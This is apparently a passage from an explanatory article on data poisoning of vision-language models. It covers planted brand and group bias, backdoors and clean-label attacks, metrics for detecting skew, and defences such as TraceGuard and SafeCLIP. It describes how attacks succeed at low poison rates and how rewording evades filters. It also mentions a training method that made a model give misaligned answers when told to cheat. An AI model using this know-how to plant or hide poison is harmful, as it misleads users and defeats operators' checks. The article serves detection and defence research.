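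General tests barely revealed the poisoning. GPT-4 scored the poisoned model's answers to unrelated questions at 5.0 out of 10, against 5.1 for the original model, but its scores for answers about OpenAI fell from 7.0 to 4.4. Answers about comparison topics changed little, so a tester who checked only other subjects would probably have missed the bias. The researchers also read the answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

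On one topic, Joe Biden, a tenth as much poison (52 examples) still raised the share of negative answers from 0 to 40 percent. Using a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, made little difference to negative steering. The researchers also applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's tuning service. The poisoned model gave negative answers about Biden 29 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the clean model.

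The idea that poisoned data would change a VLM's tone towards a brand in a photograph is still an inference. The persuasion attack that made a VLM describe junk food as healthy supports it, although that attack concerned a type of food, not a particular company. The logo research also supports it. A logo can call up a brand's name without any text in the picture, so it might activate a learned slant as the name "OpenAI" did in a written question.

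### Changing which brand comes first

Briglia and colleagues also changed an image-search ranking, but targeted gender. They again altered the model file and left the training data unchanged, this time for BLIP, a VLM that can match pictures with captions. They searched a collection of photographs with captions from the same collection, so each caption had a known correct picture. The table shows how often the first result belonged to the group the attacker favoured, and how often it was the correct picture.

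| Attacker's aim | Favoured group in first place, before → after | Correct picture in first place, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| More women | 15.2% → 65.1% | 34.8% → 11.7% |
| More men | 30.8% → 75.9% | 44.8% → 15.6% |

Judging these attacks requires both columns. In the attack that favoured women, women's share of first results more than quadrupled, while correct retrieval fell by two thirds. Part of that loss comes from the skew itself, since a search for a particular photograph of a man fails if it returns a woman. Still, a user would have noticed many poor matches. The most extreme version would look the most successful by the share of women alone, because every first result showed a woman, but the correct picture never came first.

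A brand ranking would be harder to check. Each caption in this test had one correct picture, whereas a search for "running shoes" has thousands of acceptable results. An attacker could move one company's shoes to the top without returning anything irrelevant, so a relevance score might not change. Testers would have to measure how often each brand appears near the top and compare those rates with an unpoisoned model's.

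If an attacker added many pictures of one brand's shoes captioned "best running shoes" to a model's contrastive pretraining data, the model might rank that brand higher in searches for that phrase. Girrbach and colleagues found links between words and groups of people in LAION-400M's captions, but this does not show that an attacker could add enough image-caption pairs to change a brand's ranking.

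When VLMs choose between products, their rankings can also reflect a product's label or its position in the image. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested how such models pick products from pictures of shelves, with a letter marking each choice. On photographs of real shelves, all five models favoured the letter A, GPT-6 Luna most strongly. GPT-6 Luna and the small open model Qwen3.5 0.8B also favoured the lower part of the photograph. The preference stayed with the bottom of the image when copies of the pictures were turned upside down, which moved the products from the lower shelves to the top.

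The letters labelling the products and the layout of the picture accounted for almost all the variation in the open models' choices, but in models that companies host on their own servers, differences between products mattered more than letters and layout combined. A brand might therefore appear to be favoured because its product was labelled A or placed near the bottom of the picture. A tester would need to test each product with different letters and positions before attributing its lead to the brand, and then repeat the test on an unpoisoned model before attributing the lead to an attack.

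## How skew toward groups and brands is measured

The most direct way to measure planted skew is to compare a suspect model with a clean one, meaning a model trained without the poison. Testers give both models the same pictures and questions, count the answers of a chosen kind, and subtract:

excess = rate in the suspect model − rate in the clean model

In the Shadowcast experiment, clean LLaVA-1.5 described video games as good for physical health in response to about half the pictures. If a poisoned version did so for 95 percent, the attack would account for about 45 percentage points.

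Subtracting the clean rate can mislead when that rate is already high. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, planted criticism of OpenAI shifted answers by 66 percentage points, and planted praise shifted them by 15. But only 18 percent of answers were left for the praise to change, and it changed 83 percent of those, whereas the criticism changed 70 percent of the answers open to it. The change in percentage points better describes the damage to OpenAI, and the share of available answers changed describes the strength of the attack.

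The excess covers only the kinds of answers that testers thought to count. If they count only wrong names, a model that gets every name right but adds an insult will have an excess of zero.

### Error rates for each group

When a question has a right answer, testers can compare how often the model misses true cases in each group. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 X-rays that show pneumonia, 100 of them from patients under 20. An attacker then poisons the training data for the next version so that the new model misses more cases in those patients.

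| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed among patients under 20 (100 cases) | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| Missed among everyone else (900 cases) | 180 (20%) | 180 (20%) |
| Missed overall (1,000 cases) | 200 (20%) | 240 (24%) |
| Gap between under-20s and everyone else | 0 points | 40 points |

The false negative rate for the young patients triples, rising 40 points, while the overall rate rises by only 4 points. The overall change equals the group's share of the true cases times the change in the group's own rate, here 0.1 × 40. If the group made up 1 percent of the cases, the same increase in its rate would raise the overall rate by 0.4 points.

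The gap also depends on what the group is compared with. The gap for young patients is 40 points measured against everyone else but 36 against the overall rate, because that rate includes them. The score ν from the X-ray experiments starts from the smaller figure.

A false negative gap ignores the opposite mistake, a false positive, in which the model flags something that isn't there. Equalized odds is a fairness standard that requires both error rates to match between groups. One way to express a departure from it is:

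equalized odds gap = the larger of |FNR_A − FNR_B| and |FPR_A − FPR_B|

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, and A and B are the two groups. If an upload filter catches 80 percent of unsafe pictures from each group but wrongly flags 30 percent of safe pictures from one group and 5 percent from the other, the false negative gap is zero and the equalized odds gap is 25 points. Neither measure detects harm that falls equally on both groups.

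Captions can also contain errors of this kind, such as calling a woman a man. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) measures the gap by subtracting the error rate on pictures of women from the rate on pictures of men. A caption that says only "a person" counts as correct, so a model can shrink its gap by avoiding gender. The paper therefore also reports the reveal rate, the share of captions that mention gender.

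For two newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, error rates on men and women differed by less than 1 point on two captioning sets. The gaps were larger when the models had to finish a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". On that task, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 3 to 4 points higher on men, and InternVL3.5's was 3 to 4 points higher on women.

### The tone of descriptions

A free description has no single right answer, so testers often score its sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, with another program:

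tone gap = average sentiment for group A − average sentiment for group B

Comparing sentiment catches a model that describes one group more coldly than another, but it misses stereotypes that sound pleasant. "A gentle, caring nurse" and "a skilled, decisive nurse" are both positive, but a model that used the first only for women and the second only for men would be skewed. Testers therefore also count stereotyped words. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on descriptions of men and women at work. Its method for correcting a model's answers reduced the sentiment difference by an average of 66 percent but the difference in stereotyped words by only 38 percent, so one measure cannot replace the other.

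An average also hides rare insults. If a model calls one man in 200 a thief, the tone gap barely changes, but that man's reputation still suffers. Counting accusations and slurs separately would detect such cases.

### The make-up of search results

For a ranking, testers can compare each group's share of the top results with the share they would expect. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, use a measure called MaxSkew:

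MaxSkew@k = the largest value, over all groups g, of log(share of g in the top k results ÷ expected share of g)

The searched collections contain equal numbers of men and women, so the expected share of men is one half. If a search for "a photo of a doctor" returns eight men and two women in the top ten, the men's actual share divided by their expected share is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The score is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.47. An even split scores 0, and ten men score 0.69, the maximum with two equal groups.

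The score doesn't depend on order within the top ten, so five men followed by five women would score 0 even if most users looked only at the first row. It also doesn't show which group the results favour. Nor does it measure relevance, which fell by two thirds when Briglia and colleagues tampered with an image-search model to favour women. Testers can cover these gaps by reporting each group's share of the results at several cutoffs, along with how often the correct picture appears.

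### Brands named wrongly or too often

Brand tests need at least two counts:

false attribution rate = pictures without brand B that the model identifies as B ÷ all pictures without brand B

mention rate = answers that name B ÷ all answers

Suppose testers have photographs of 200 kettles, 50 of them made by company B. A clean model correctly identifies 48 of B's kettles and mistakes 3 of the other 150 for B's. Its false attribution rate is 2 percent (3 of 150) and its mention rate is 25.5 percent (51 of 200). The table compares this model with two poisoned ones.

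| Model | Behaviour | False attribution rate | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mistakes 3 other kettles for B's | 2% | 25.5% |
| Poisoned to misname | Mistakes 33 other kettles for B's | 22% | 40.5% |
| Poisoned to advertise | Identifies kettles as the clean model does, but recommends B in 30 more answers | 2% | 40.5% |

The mention rate rises in both poisoned models, but only the false attribution rate shows which one misidentifies products. A program that searches answers for the name "B" cannot tell a false attribution from any other mention, so testers need either a question that asks only for the maker or a judge who reads the answers. The search would also miss slogans and nicknames, and neither rate measures whether mentions are flattering.

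The logo study by Li and colleagues counts any text a model reports in a wordless logo as an error, even when the model identifies the right brand, so a high error rate is not evidence that the model assigns products to the wrong company.

In the same study, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, scored 91 to 99 percent at reading logos that the researchers had blurred, turned, mirrored or recoloured. The scores fell to between 51 and 59 percent when black rectangles covered part of the logo. In customers' photographs, a hand or a fold of cloth often hides part of a logo, so a brand test that uses only clean logos will probably understate the errors.

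### Counterfactual images

Photographs of different groups also differ in what else they show. In their 2025 study, Hirota and colleagues trained programs to guess from a list of the objects in a photograph whether it showed a man or a woman. Across four widely used test sets, the guesses were right 71 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A model that describes men and women differently may therefore be responding partly to the objects around them.

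Counterfactual images reduce this problem by changing one attribute and holding the rest constant. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations, and used an image-editing model to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. They instructed the model to change the face but keep the background, clothing, pose, lighting, expression and approximate age the same. In checks, 97.9 percent of the 480 pictures showed the intended race and gender.

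Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cultural Counterfactuals*, did the reverse, because a face reveals little about religion, nationality or wealth. They kept the person and changed the place:

1. They collected real photographs of places that people had already labelled, such as mosques and churches, and generated 7,200 portraits of people.
2. An image-editing model placed each person in one scene of every type, so that each set showed the same person in several places.
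3. Programs rejected a picture if it looked too unlike either source, or if a VLM could not recognise the place after software had removed the person.
4. The researchers regenerated the failures in five rounds and discarded any set that was still incomplete.

The result was 59,800 pictures in 10,300 sets. To score numerical answers, they compare each answer with the average for its own set:

deviation for place c = average, over all sets, of (answer for c − average answer in that set)

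Suppose a model proposes a salary of $150,000 for a person in a church, $150,000 in a temple and $120,000 in a mosque. The average is $140,000, so the mosque's deviation from it is −$20,000. If the person's age or clothes raised all three offers by the same amount, the deviation would not change. Results were harsher in a sentence-completion test, where some models called a person shown in a mosque a "terrorist", or a person in a poor neighbourhood a "bad influence on society".

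Generated pictures have their own faults. Howard and colleagues switched to real backgrounds after an image generator put Christian crosses on mosques in their first trials. Editing a face can also change the person's apparent age, expression, hair or collar. If an editing tool made women smile more than men, the smiles might explain why a model describes women in friendlier terms. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns with other editing tools, but they describe their results as disparities under one editing procedure, not as the effect of race or gender alone.

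Filtering can introduce a slant too. The checking model rejected 69.4 percent of the photographs meant to show income levels, mostly middle- and high-income scenes that it misclassified as poorer, so the remaining pictures may show wealth more plainly than ordinary photographs do. An image generator may also have learned the same stereotypes as the model under test. For this reason, Hirota and colleagues (2025) avoided generated edits and changed pictures only by simple means, such as shifting colours, blurring backgrounds and blacking out objects.

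Uncontrolled photographs can overstate or understate a skew. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on their matched pictures with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs. They measured how far the answers for each group departed from the answers for all groups together, with 0 meaning no difference. On a salary question, the score for Middle Eastern people was 25.8 with ordinary photographs and 2.1 with matched ones. On an education question, the score for Black people rose from 2.5 with ordinary photographs to 4.9 with matched ones.

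### A hundred traits in five wordings

*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRAS, a benchmark that covers gender, race, age and skin tone. It uses 5,010 photographs of faces and 100 personality traits that nobody can see in a face, such as "courageous" and "snobbish". Testers ask about each trait in five ways, including "Is the person in the image courageous?" and "Does the person look courageous?", for a total of 2.5 million queries per model. They record the probability the model assigns to "Yes", which can reveal a leaning too weak to change the answer.

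GRAS score = average, over the four attributes, of the number of traits on which groups differ significantly in at least one wording

"Significantly" means that chance alone would produce a difference this large at most one time in 20. On a scale of 0 to 100, the five models scored between 98 and 100. LLaVA-1.5 scored lowest, at 98, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 99, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 100.

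These scores show whether a difference exists but not how large it is, and with thousands of photographs even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Even an unbiased model would average somewhere between 5 and 23, depending on how closely the wordings agree, because each trait has five chances to cross a 5 percent threshold by luck. The main problem for detecting poisoning is that a model that already scores 99 can hardly score higher after an attack. The average probabilities for each group would be a better way to detect it.

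Those averages also show the direction of the skew. All five models linked men with most of the negative traits at above-average rates, and women with almost none. For Middle Eastern people, the share of negative traits was at least 88 percent. The models favoured women on this measure, but when Chen and colleagues showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked who earned more, the models favoured men. These results don't conflict, because being thought pleasant is a different advantage from being thought well paid.

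### How refusals hide skew

Many models now decline to judge people from photographs. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 questions from each of four older benchmarks. It counted "unsure" as a refusal, because neither response helps compare groups. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 percent of the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 percent, and the open model InternVL3.5 refused 61 to 80 percent. A 97 percent refusal rate leaves only nine usable answers out of 300.

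A model's refusals can also be skewed. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image-editing models from OpenAI and Google to make generated faces look like members of particular groups. OpenAI's model refused more often when the request contained "gay" than when it contained "straight". It sometimes refused and sometimes complied with an identical request, so a single attempt is a poor measure of its behaviour. Both companies' models almost always refused to judge from a photograph whether someone was gay, but they often complied when asked to make a face look gay. A classifier could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 percent of the time.

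Testers can measure the difference in refusals directly:

refusal gap = share of requests refused for group A − share refused for group B

Some of the backdoors in *BackdoorVLM* make a model refuse harmless questions, so a test that discards refusals would miss this planted behaviour.

In their 2026 study, Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by never asking about the person in the picture. They attach a photograph with the words "I've attached my photo" and then request something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a college-level term, or the answer to an exam question. None of the models in their refusal check declined these requests. The researchers then compare the results across the apparent gender and race of the supposed user, with a normalised distance:

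score = 100 × ½ × (sum over groups of |observed share − equal share|) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ number of groups)

Suppose 90 of 100 stories with a mechanic as the main character went to users who looked male. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 away from an equal share of 0.5, so the score is 80. The researchers average these scores over many jobs, personality traits and other details. The table gives results for five of the 20 models.

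| Model | Story, gender | Story, race | Explanation, gender | Explanation, race | Exam, gender | Exam, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

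A gender score of 14.5 means a split of about 57 to 43, and a score of 48 means a split of about 74 to 26. On stories, company-hosted models averaged 19.0 and open models averaged 29.3. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

The researchers argue that the photograph contains no evidence of what the user knows or likes, so a simpler explanation of physics for a woman can rest only on a stereotype. They offer this as a reply to the objection that a model might reasonably tailor its answers to the user. They allow a story's main character to share the user's gender and count only details such as occupation. They also leave out age, because simpler explanations for children are sensible. The reply is convincing for explanations but weaker for stories, where a user might welcome a character from a similar background.

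Rare jobs can also inflate the average score, because a job that appears in only one story necessarily scores 100. And because the tasks never concern the person in the picture, a model poisoned to insult people in photographs could pass. This method complements tests of descriptions but cannot replace them.

### Associations that don't reach the answer

A model's answers can also contradict its internal associations. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated more than 800 pictures of workers of ambiguous gender in 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, three of four open models almost always wrote "the person". When told to guess male or female, the models mostly guessed male. All four guessed male for hairdressers 88 to 97 percent of the time, although 92 percent of US hairdressers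 are women.

To see what the models associated with the pictures, the researchers examined the numbers that represent each image patch at each layer, or processing step, inside the model. They converted these numbers into the form the model uses for words, found the 20 closest words from a balanced list of male and female terms, and calculated a score called LALS:

LALS = (female words − male words) ÷ 20

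If 15 of the 20 words are female, the score is 0.5. A picture's score is the average for the 5 percent of patches with the strongest leanings. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply near the output, in several cases below zero. The models usually guessed that these workers were male. No occupation had a male association inside the model and a female answer.

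Several checks support the measurement. Scenes without people scored close to zero, and shuffling the male and female labels on the word list removed 98 percent of the signal. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results. Adding a "female" direction to a model's internal numbers changed a male answer to a female one, while a random change of the same size did not. But every score depends on the conversion into words, and the researchers have not tested how much a different conversion would change the results. Three of the four models date from 2024, and the largest has 8 billion parameters.

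The researchers acknowledge that forcing a model to guess is an artificial test, because few real users do so. Their practical concern is systems that use a model's internal numbers to rank or screen pictures. Such a system could inherit a skew that never appears in the model's written answers. If poisoned web data had changed those numbers, testing only the written answers might miss the change.

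Clothing colour also changed the scores. A pink hat roughly halved the male leaning for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female leaning for nurses compared with blue scrubs. If clothing colour changed along with gender in a set of counterfactual images, the scores would therefore reflect both.

### What brand tests lack

Studies of skew toward groups can use the same pictures. Malik and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and the 2026 study by Hirota and colleagues all used pictures from FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 faces labelled by race, gender and age. Brand research has no equivalent in common use. Li and colleagues used LogoDet-3K, a public set of logo pictures, which suits a test of logo reading but does not show the same product under several brand names.

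A standard set of brand pictures might show the same kettle with company A's logo, with company B's and with none. Swapping logos can produce contradictory pictures, because a product's shape can also identify its maker. If a pair of shoes had one company's sole and another's logo, a model could be right to name either company.

Brand tests lack a definition of a neutral answer. If two pictures differ only in a person's race, a fair model should suggest the same salary for both, but two companies' kettles may differ in quality, so equal treatment is not obviously fair. If one of five brands sells 40 percent of all kettles and gets 30 percent of a model's recommendations, it gets more than an equal share (20 percent) but less than its share of sales. The best reference for detecting poison is the rate at which a clean model recommends the brand. A regulator checking whether the model treats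 companies fairly would need a different standard, because the clean model could be unfair too.

Repeated sampling of varied prompts is also missing. Howard and colleagues asked every question three times with different random settings, Malik and colleagues used five wordings, and Datta and colleagues repeated each request five times. The logo study mostly had its models choose the most probable word at each step, which gives one answer per question and no estimate of how often another brand would have appeared.

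The tampered BMW models and Parikh's running-shoe questions showed that wording matters at least as much for brands as for people. A useful brand test would include several everyday questions about each picture, repeat each question, and report both the average and the range of the results.

### What a score means

Researchers disagree about whether these scores measure a model's bias or the details of the test. In a 2025 study by Hirota and colleagues, blacking out 10 percent of the objects in the pictures changed one model's gender score by an average of 20 percent. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166 percent on one test set. Blurring the background also changed another model's answer from "No" to "Yes" on whether a person could become a salesperson. The researchers conclude that benchmarks often measure how models respond to scenery instead of gender, and they recommend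 publishing each score with its sensitivity to such changes.

However, their percentages are relative to the original gap, so a large percentage may describe a small change. A gap that grows from 2 points to 5, for example, has grown by 150 percent. Chen and colleagues' matched pictures also address part of the criticism, because differences between groups remained when the scenery stayed the same.

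Whether to control for the surroundings in a photograph depends on what the tester wants to know. Testing on ordinary photographs shows what users will experience, including errors caused by the surroundings. For example, if photographs of women contain more kitchenware and a model therefore calls more women cooks, those women still get the wrong job title. Testing on photographs with matched surroundings helps to explain why such errors occur.

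Changing the answer format can reverse the result. GPT-5 tended to choose the man as more educated when it compared two versions of one photograph, one showing a man and the other a woman. But it rated women as more educated when it saw one picture at a time and chose from four education levels. The table, from the same study by Chen and colleagues, shows how far models' choices were from an even split, on average, when they compared pairs of race and gender groups. A distance of 50 points would mean that the models always chose the same group.

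| Model | Who earns more | Who is more educated | Who is safer to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 42 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 39 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 39 | 18 | 26 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38 | 25 | 29 |

The models' ranking on the income question is exactly reversed on the safety question, so which model is most biased depends on the question. Examples in the prompt can also reverse a model's bias. On one pronoun test, Xiang and colleagues found that the error rate of a model called MiniCPM was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After they showed it eight examples that all featured women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. In their captioning tests, the gender gap changed while the usual scores for caption quality stayed stable.

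Bias scores could mainly reflect the question asked, or each question could detect one of a model's many separate biases. The 2026 results from Hirota and colleagues fit the second interpretation better. Scores on different tasks were nearly unrelated, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.21, but models with more gender skew on a task also tended to have more racial skew on it (0.49 to 0.93). Random noise could explain the first pattern more easily than the second. The scores seem to measure something real but narrow, so an operator should test the task its system performs, since a low score on exam questions is little reassurance about captions.

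These disputes matter less when the aim is to detect a change. If testers give a clean model and a suspect one the same pictures, wording and answer format, effects shared by both models cancel out when the results are compared. Suppose kitchenware in the photographs produces a 6-point gender gap in each model. If the suspect model's total gap is 10 points, the other 4 points come from a difference between the models.

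## How poisoning is told apart from ordinary bias, and removed

A 4-point difference in score between a suspect model and a clean one is not enough to establish poisoning, because poisoning is deliberate and the score does not show intent. New training data or a different judge of answers could have caused the same difference without any attacker.

Suppose a photo service updates its VLM, and the new version recommends company B's kettles more often than the old one did. To decide whether somebody planted the preference, the operator can compare the model with a clean one, find out when the preference appeared, check how narrow it is, and look for the training examples that caused it.

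### Evidence of intent

Few operators have a clean model, and even researchers take cleanness partly on trust. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) assumed that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 was clean. Training runs also differ by chance. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same poisoned data, and the attack succeeded 34 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. An operator therefore needs several clean runs to learn how much the kettle recommendations vary without poison.

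A sharp change between model versions narrows the search to the data and training steps added in between. Alone, it is weak evidence of an attack, because Parikh found that ordinary preference training also shifts brand recommendations.

A narrow effect is stronger evidence of poisoning than a broad one. If the model now favours B's kettles but treats B's toasters as before, a general change in its preferences would not explain this well. Poisoning can be similarly narrow, as when planted criticism of OpenAI barely changed a chatbot's answers on related topics. A preference that appears only after an odd phrase would be even more suspicious.

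But training can also create trigger-like behaviour by accident. Developers sometimes pair examples of cheating with an instruction that openly asks for cheating, hoping that the model will cheat only when asked. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mixed such examples with ordinary ones. When given the instruction to cheat, the trained model gave misaligned answers (ones at odds with its developers' wishes) to unrelated questions up to 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the model without this training. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate hardly changed.

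The strongest evidence of what caused a preference comes from removing training examples and retraining the model. If the preference disappears without a certain set of examples, but remains when the same number of random examples are removed, that set was responsible. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on a backdoor called BadCLIP++. The attack succeeded 88.7 percent of the time with all the data, 88.8 percent after random removal, and 4.2 percent after they removed the examples their filter had selected. Retraining is practical for a small tuning set but rarely for a model trained on billions of web pictures.

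Poisoned examples are hardest to find when their captions are true. Bansal and colleagues tried an older method that looks for poisoned examples during training. It found 65 percent of 1,500 pictures that had a visible patch and a false caption, but only 3 of 1,500 when the captions were correct.

Proving which pictures caused the bias does not show that anyone planted them deliberately. They might come from B's online catalogue, which a crawler copied many times by accident. To show intent, an investigator would need facts from outside the model, such as who uploaded the pictures and whether apparently separate websites belong to one owner. Hidden pixel changes that move a kettle's features towards another product would also be hard to explain as an accident.

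### How many pictures a test needs

All of this presupposes that the rise is real. The usual formula for the number of pictures is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of pictures for each model, p₁ is the clean model's share of favourable answers, and p₂ is the suspect model's. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance (its power) of detecting a real difference as large as the one between p₁ and p₂.

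For a rise from 50 to 60 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so the tester needs about 390 pictures per model. A rise from 50 to 52 percent takes about 9,800, because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so an effect one fifth the size needs 25 times as many pictures. When insults are rare, detecting even a doubling in the share of insulting descriptions, from 1 to 2 percent, takes about 2,300 pictures per model.

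The formula assumes that the two models are tested on different pictures. Testing both on the same pictures can reduce the number needed, because only changed answers matter. If 12 percent of answers become favourable and 2 percent stop being favourable, the rise is again 10 points, but about 110 pictures are enough.

Poisoning is harder to detect when the tester doesn't know which brand the attacker chose. Testing 1,000 brands at the 5 percent significance level produces about 50 false alarms even if none of the brands were attacked. If an attacker had promoted five of them by 10 points each, the test would flag about 54 brands, including about four of the five promoted ones.

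Dividing the 5 percent risk by 1,000 makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it raises the number of pictures needed to about 1,200 per brand and model, or 2.4 million answers in total. Testing only the 54 flagged brands again takes fewer answers. On average, two or three false alarms and three of the four real cases would be flagged again. The second test needs new pictures because the false alarms came from luck with the first ones.

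Larger samples do little to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one picture in 1,000 contains the trigger object, a sample of 9,800 contains about ten of them, and a backdoor that worked on all ten would move the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Filtering before training

Content hashes don't detect poison that was already in the data when it was hashed, so dataset builders also filter by content. The usual filter drops image-text pairs with low CLIP similarity. When Li and colleagues applied it to a dataset poisoned with the clean-label attack Shadowcast, it removed none of the poisoned pairs.

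Their own filter, TraceGuard, exploits something an attacker cannot easily avoid. A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it towards the same wrong answer, so they tend to share something even when each looks normal. TraceGuard looks for such links with a public CLIP model, before any training. One of its six measures is:

support for example i = average similarity between caption i and the captions of the 10 pictures most like picture i

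If the encoder places a picture of a salad among pictures of cheeseburgers, the neighbouring captions are about burgers and give little support to a caption about healthy salad. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the data, and for phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks all examples in several ways, picks out those near the top of several rankings, and uses shared phrases or sudden drops in the scores to decide how many to remove. It doesn't need the poison rate as an input.

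Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9 percent of the poisoned examples and 23.0 percent of the clean ones. Against Shadowcast, filtering cut the attack's success rate from 97.2 to 0.2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 90 to 72 percent. Removing only the poisoned examples lowered accuracy just as much, so they had evidently also taught the model something useful.

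Removing most of the poison does not always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91 percent of the examples planted by ToxicTextCLIP, which uses carefully chosen false captions, yet the attack still succeeded 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than before. TraceGuard found every example planted by BadCLIP++ in the main comparison, but in a separate series of tests it missed all of them at all four poison rates below 5 percent. Poison planted on the web would usually make up far less than 5 percent of the data.

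The choice of CLIP model also changes what the filter detects. With two of the four alternatives that the researchers tried, TraceGuard found only 2 to 3 percent of the Shadowcast poison. With a third, it found all of the poison but discarded half the clean data. Attackers who know the method can also adapt to it. By varying the wording of one backdoor's examples, the researchers reduced the share that TraceGuard found from 100 to 13 percent without weakening the attack.

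For an operator looking for evidence of an attack, the main concern is that the filter removes data even when there is no poison. It removed 5 to 10 percent of three unpoisoned datasets and 20 percent of a mixture of four sources. When no cutoff stands out, TraceGuard falls back on its smallest initial cut, 1 percent. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm.

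### Constraints during training

Some defences keep the doubtful data but limit what the model can learn from it. SafeCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) describe in *Better Safe than Sorry*, works during contrastive pretraining. Poison takes hold quickly at this stage: at a poison rate of 0.01 percent, a single pass through the data was enough to make poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore delays the matching of pictures with captions:

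1. It trains on pictures alone and on captions alone, so that a cat picture moves towards other cats and a false caption about planes moves towards other planes.
2. It matches all pictures with their captions once, very gently.
3. It classes the pairs that now agree best as safe, and matches pictures with captions only within that group.
4. It keeps training on the remaining pictures and captions separately, and enlarges the safe group by 1 percent of the data after each pass.

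In a test of SafeCLIP on 1 million image-caption pairs, the first group it marked as safe held about 11 percent of the data. Only 0.000375 percent of that group was poisoned, compared with 0.05 percent of the full dataset. SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of attacks on specific pictures from 93.75 percent to zero, and that of most backdoor attacks to zero, with little change in the model's accuracy.

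SafeCLIP did worse when other teams tested it. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used more poison. On one dataset, a backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the picture succeeded against SafeCLIP 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in the original test. In the re-test by Li and colleagues, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of BadCLIP++ by 64 points but raised that of a simple patch backdoor by 75. Both teams were promoting rival methods. Li's team also used only 100,000 pairs for these two attacks, and SafeCLIP's designers had found that it separates poison much better with 1 million.

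Zhang and colleagues give each picture a new caption instead. Their method compares a picture with a pool of captions, patch by patch and word by word, and chooses the caption with the lowest cost:

cost = smallest possible sum of (share of patch u assigned to word v) × (1 − similarity of u and v)

The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to move goods from several sources to several destinations. Here the patches are the sources and the words are the destinations. A picture of a dog with the false caption "a boat at sea" should end up with a caption about a dog, because "boat" and "sea" match none of its patches well. The faint-pattern backdoor that got past SafeCLIP never succeeded against this method, but attacks on chosen pictures still succeeded 6.25 percent of the time on one dataset. The matching also takes extra computing, which the researchers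 say could limit the method's use on very large datasets.

*Semantic Shield*, by Ishmam and Thomas, uses a language model as a source of outside knowledge to list the visible features each caption implies, such as paws and fur for a dog. Training then penalises the image-understanding model for attending to parts of the picture that match none of these features, such as an attacker's patch in the corner. It also gives less weight to image-caption pairs that match poorly overall. On one dataset, a patch backdoor put the attacker's caption first in 90.7 percent of searches without the defence and 0.9 percent with it.

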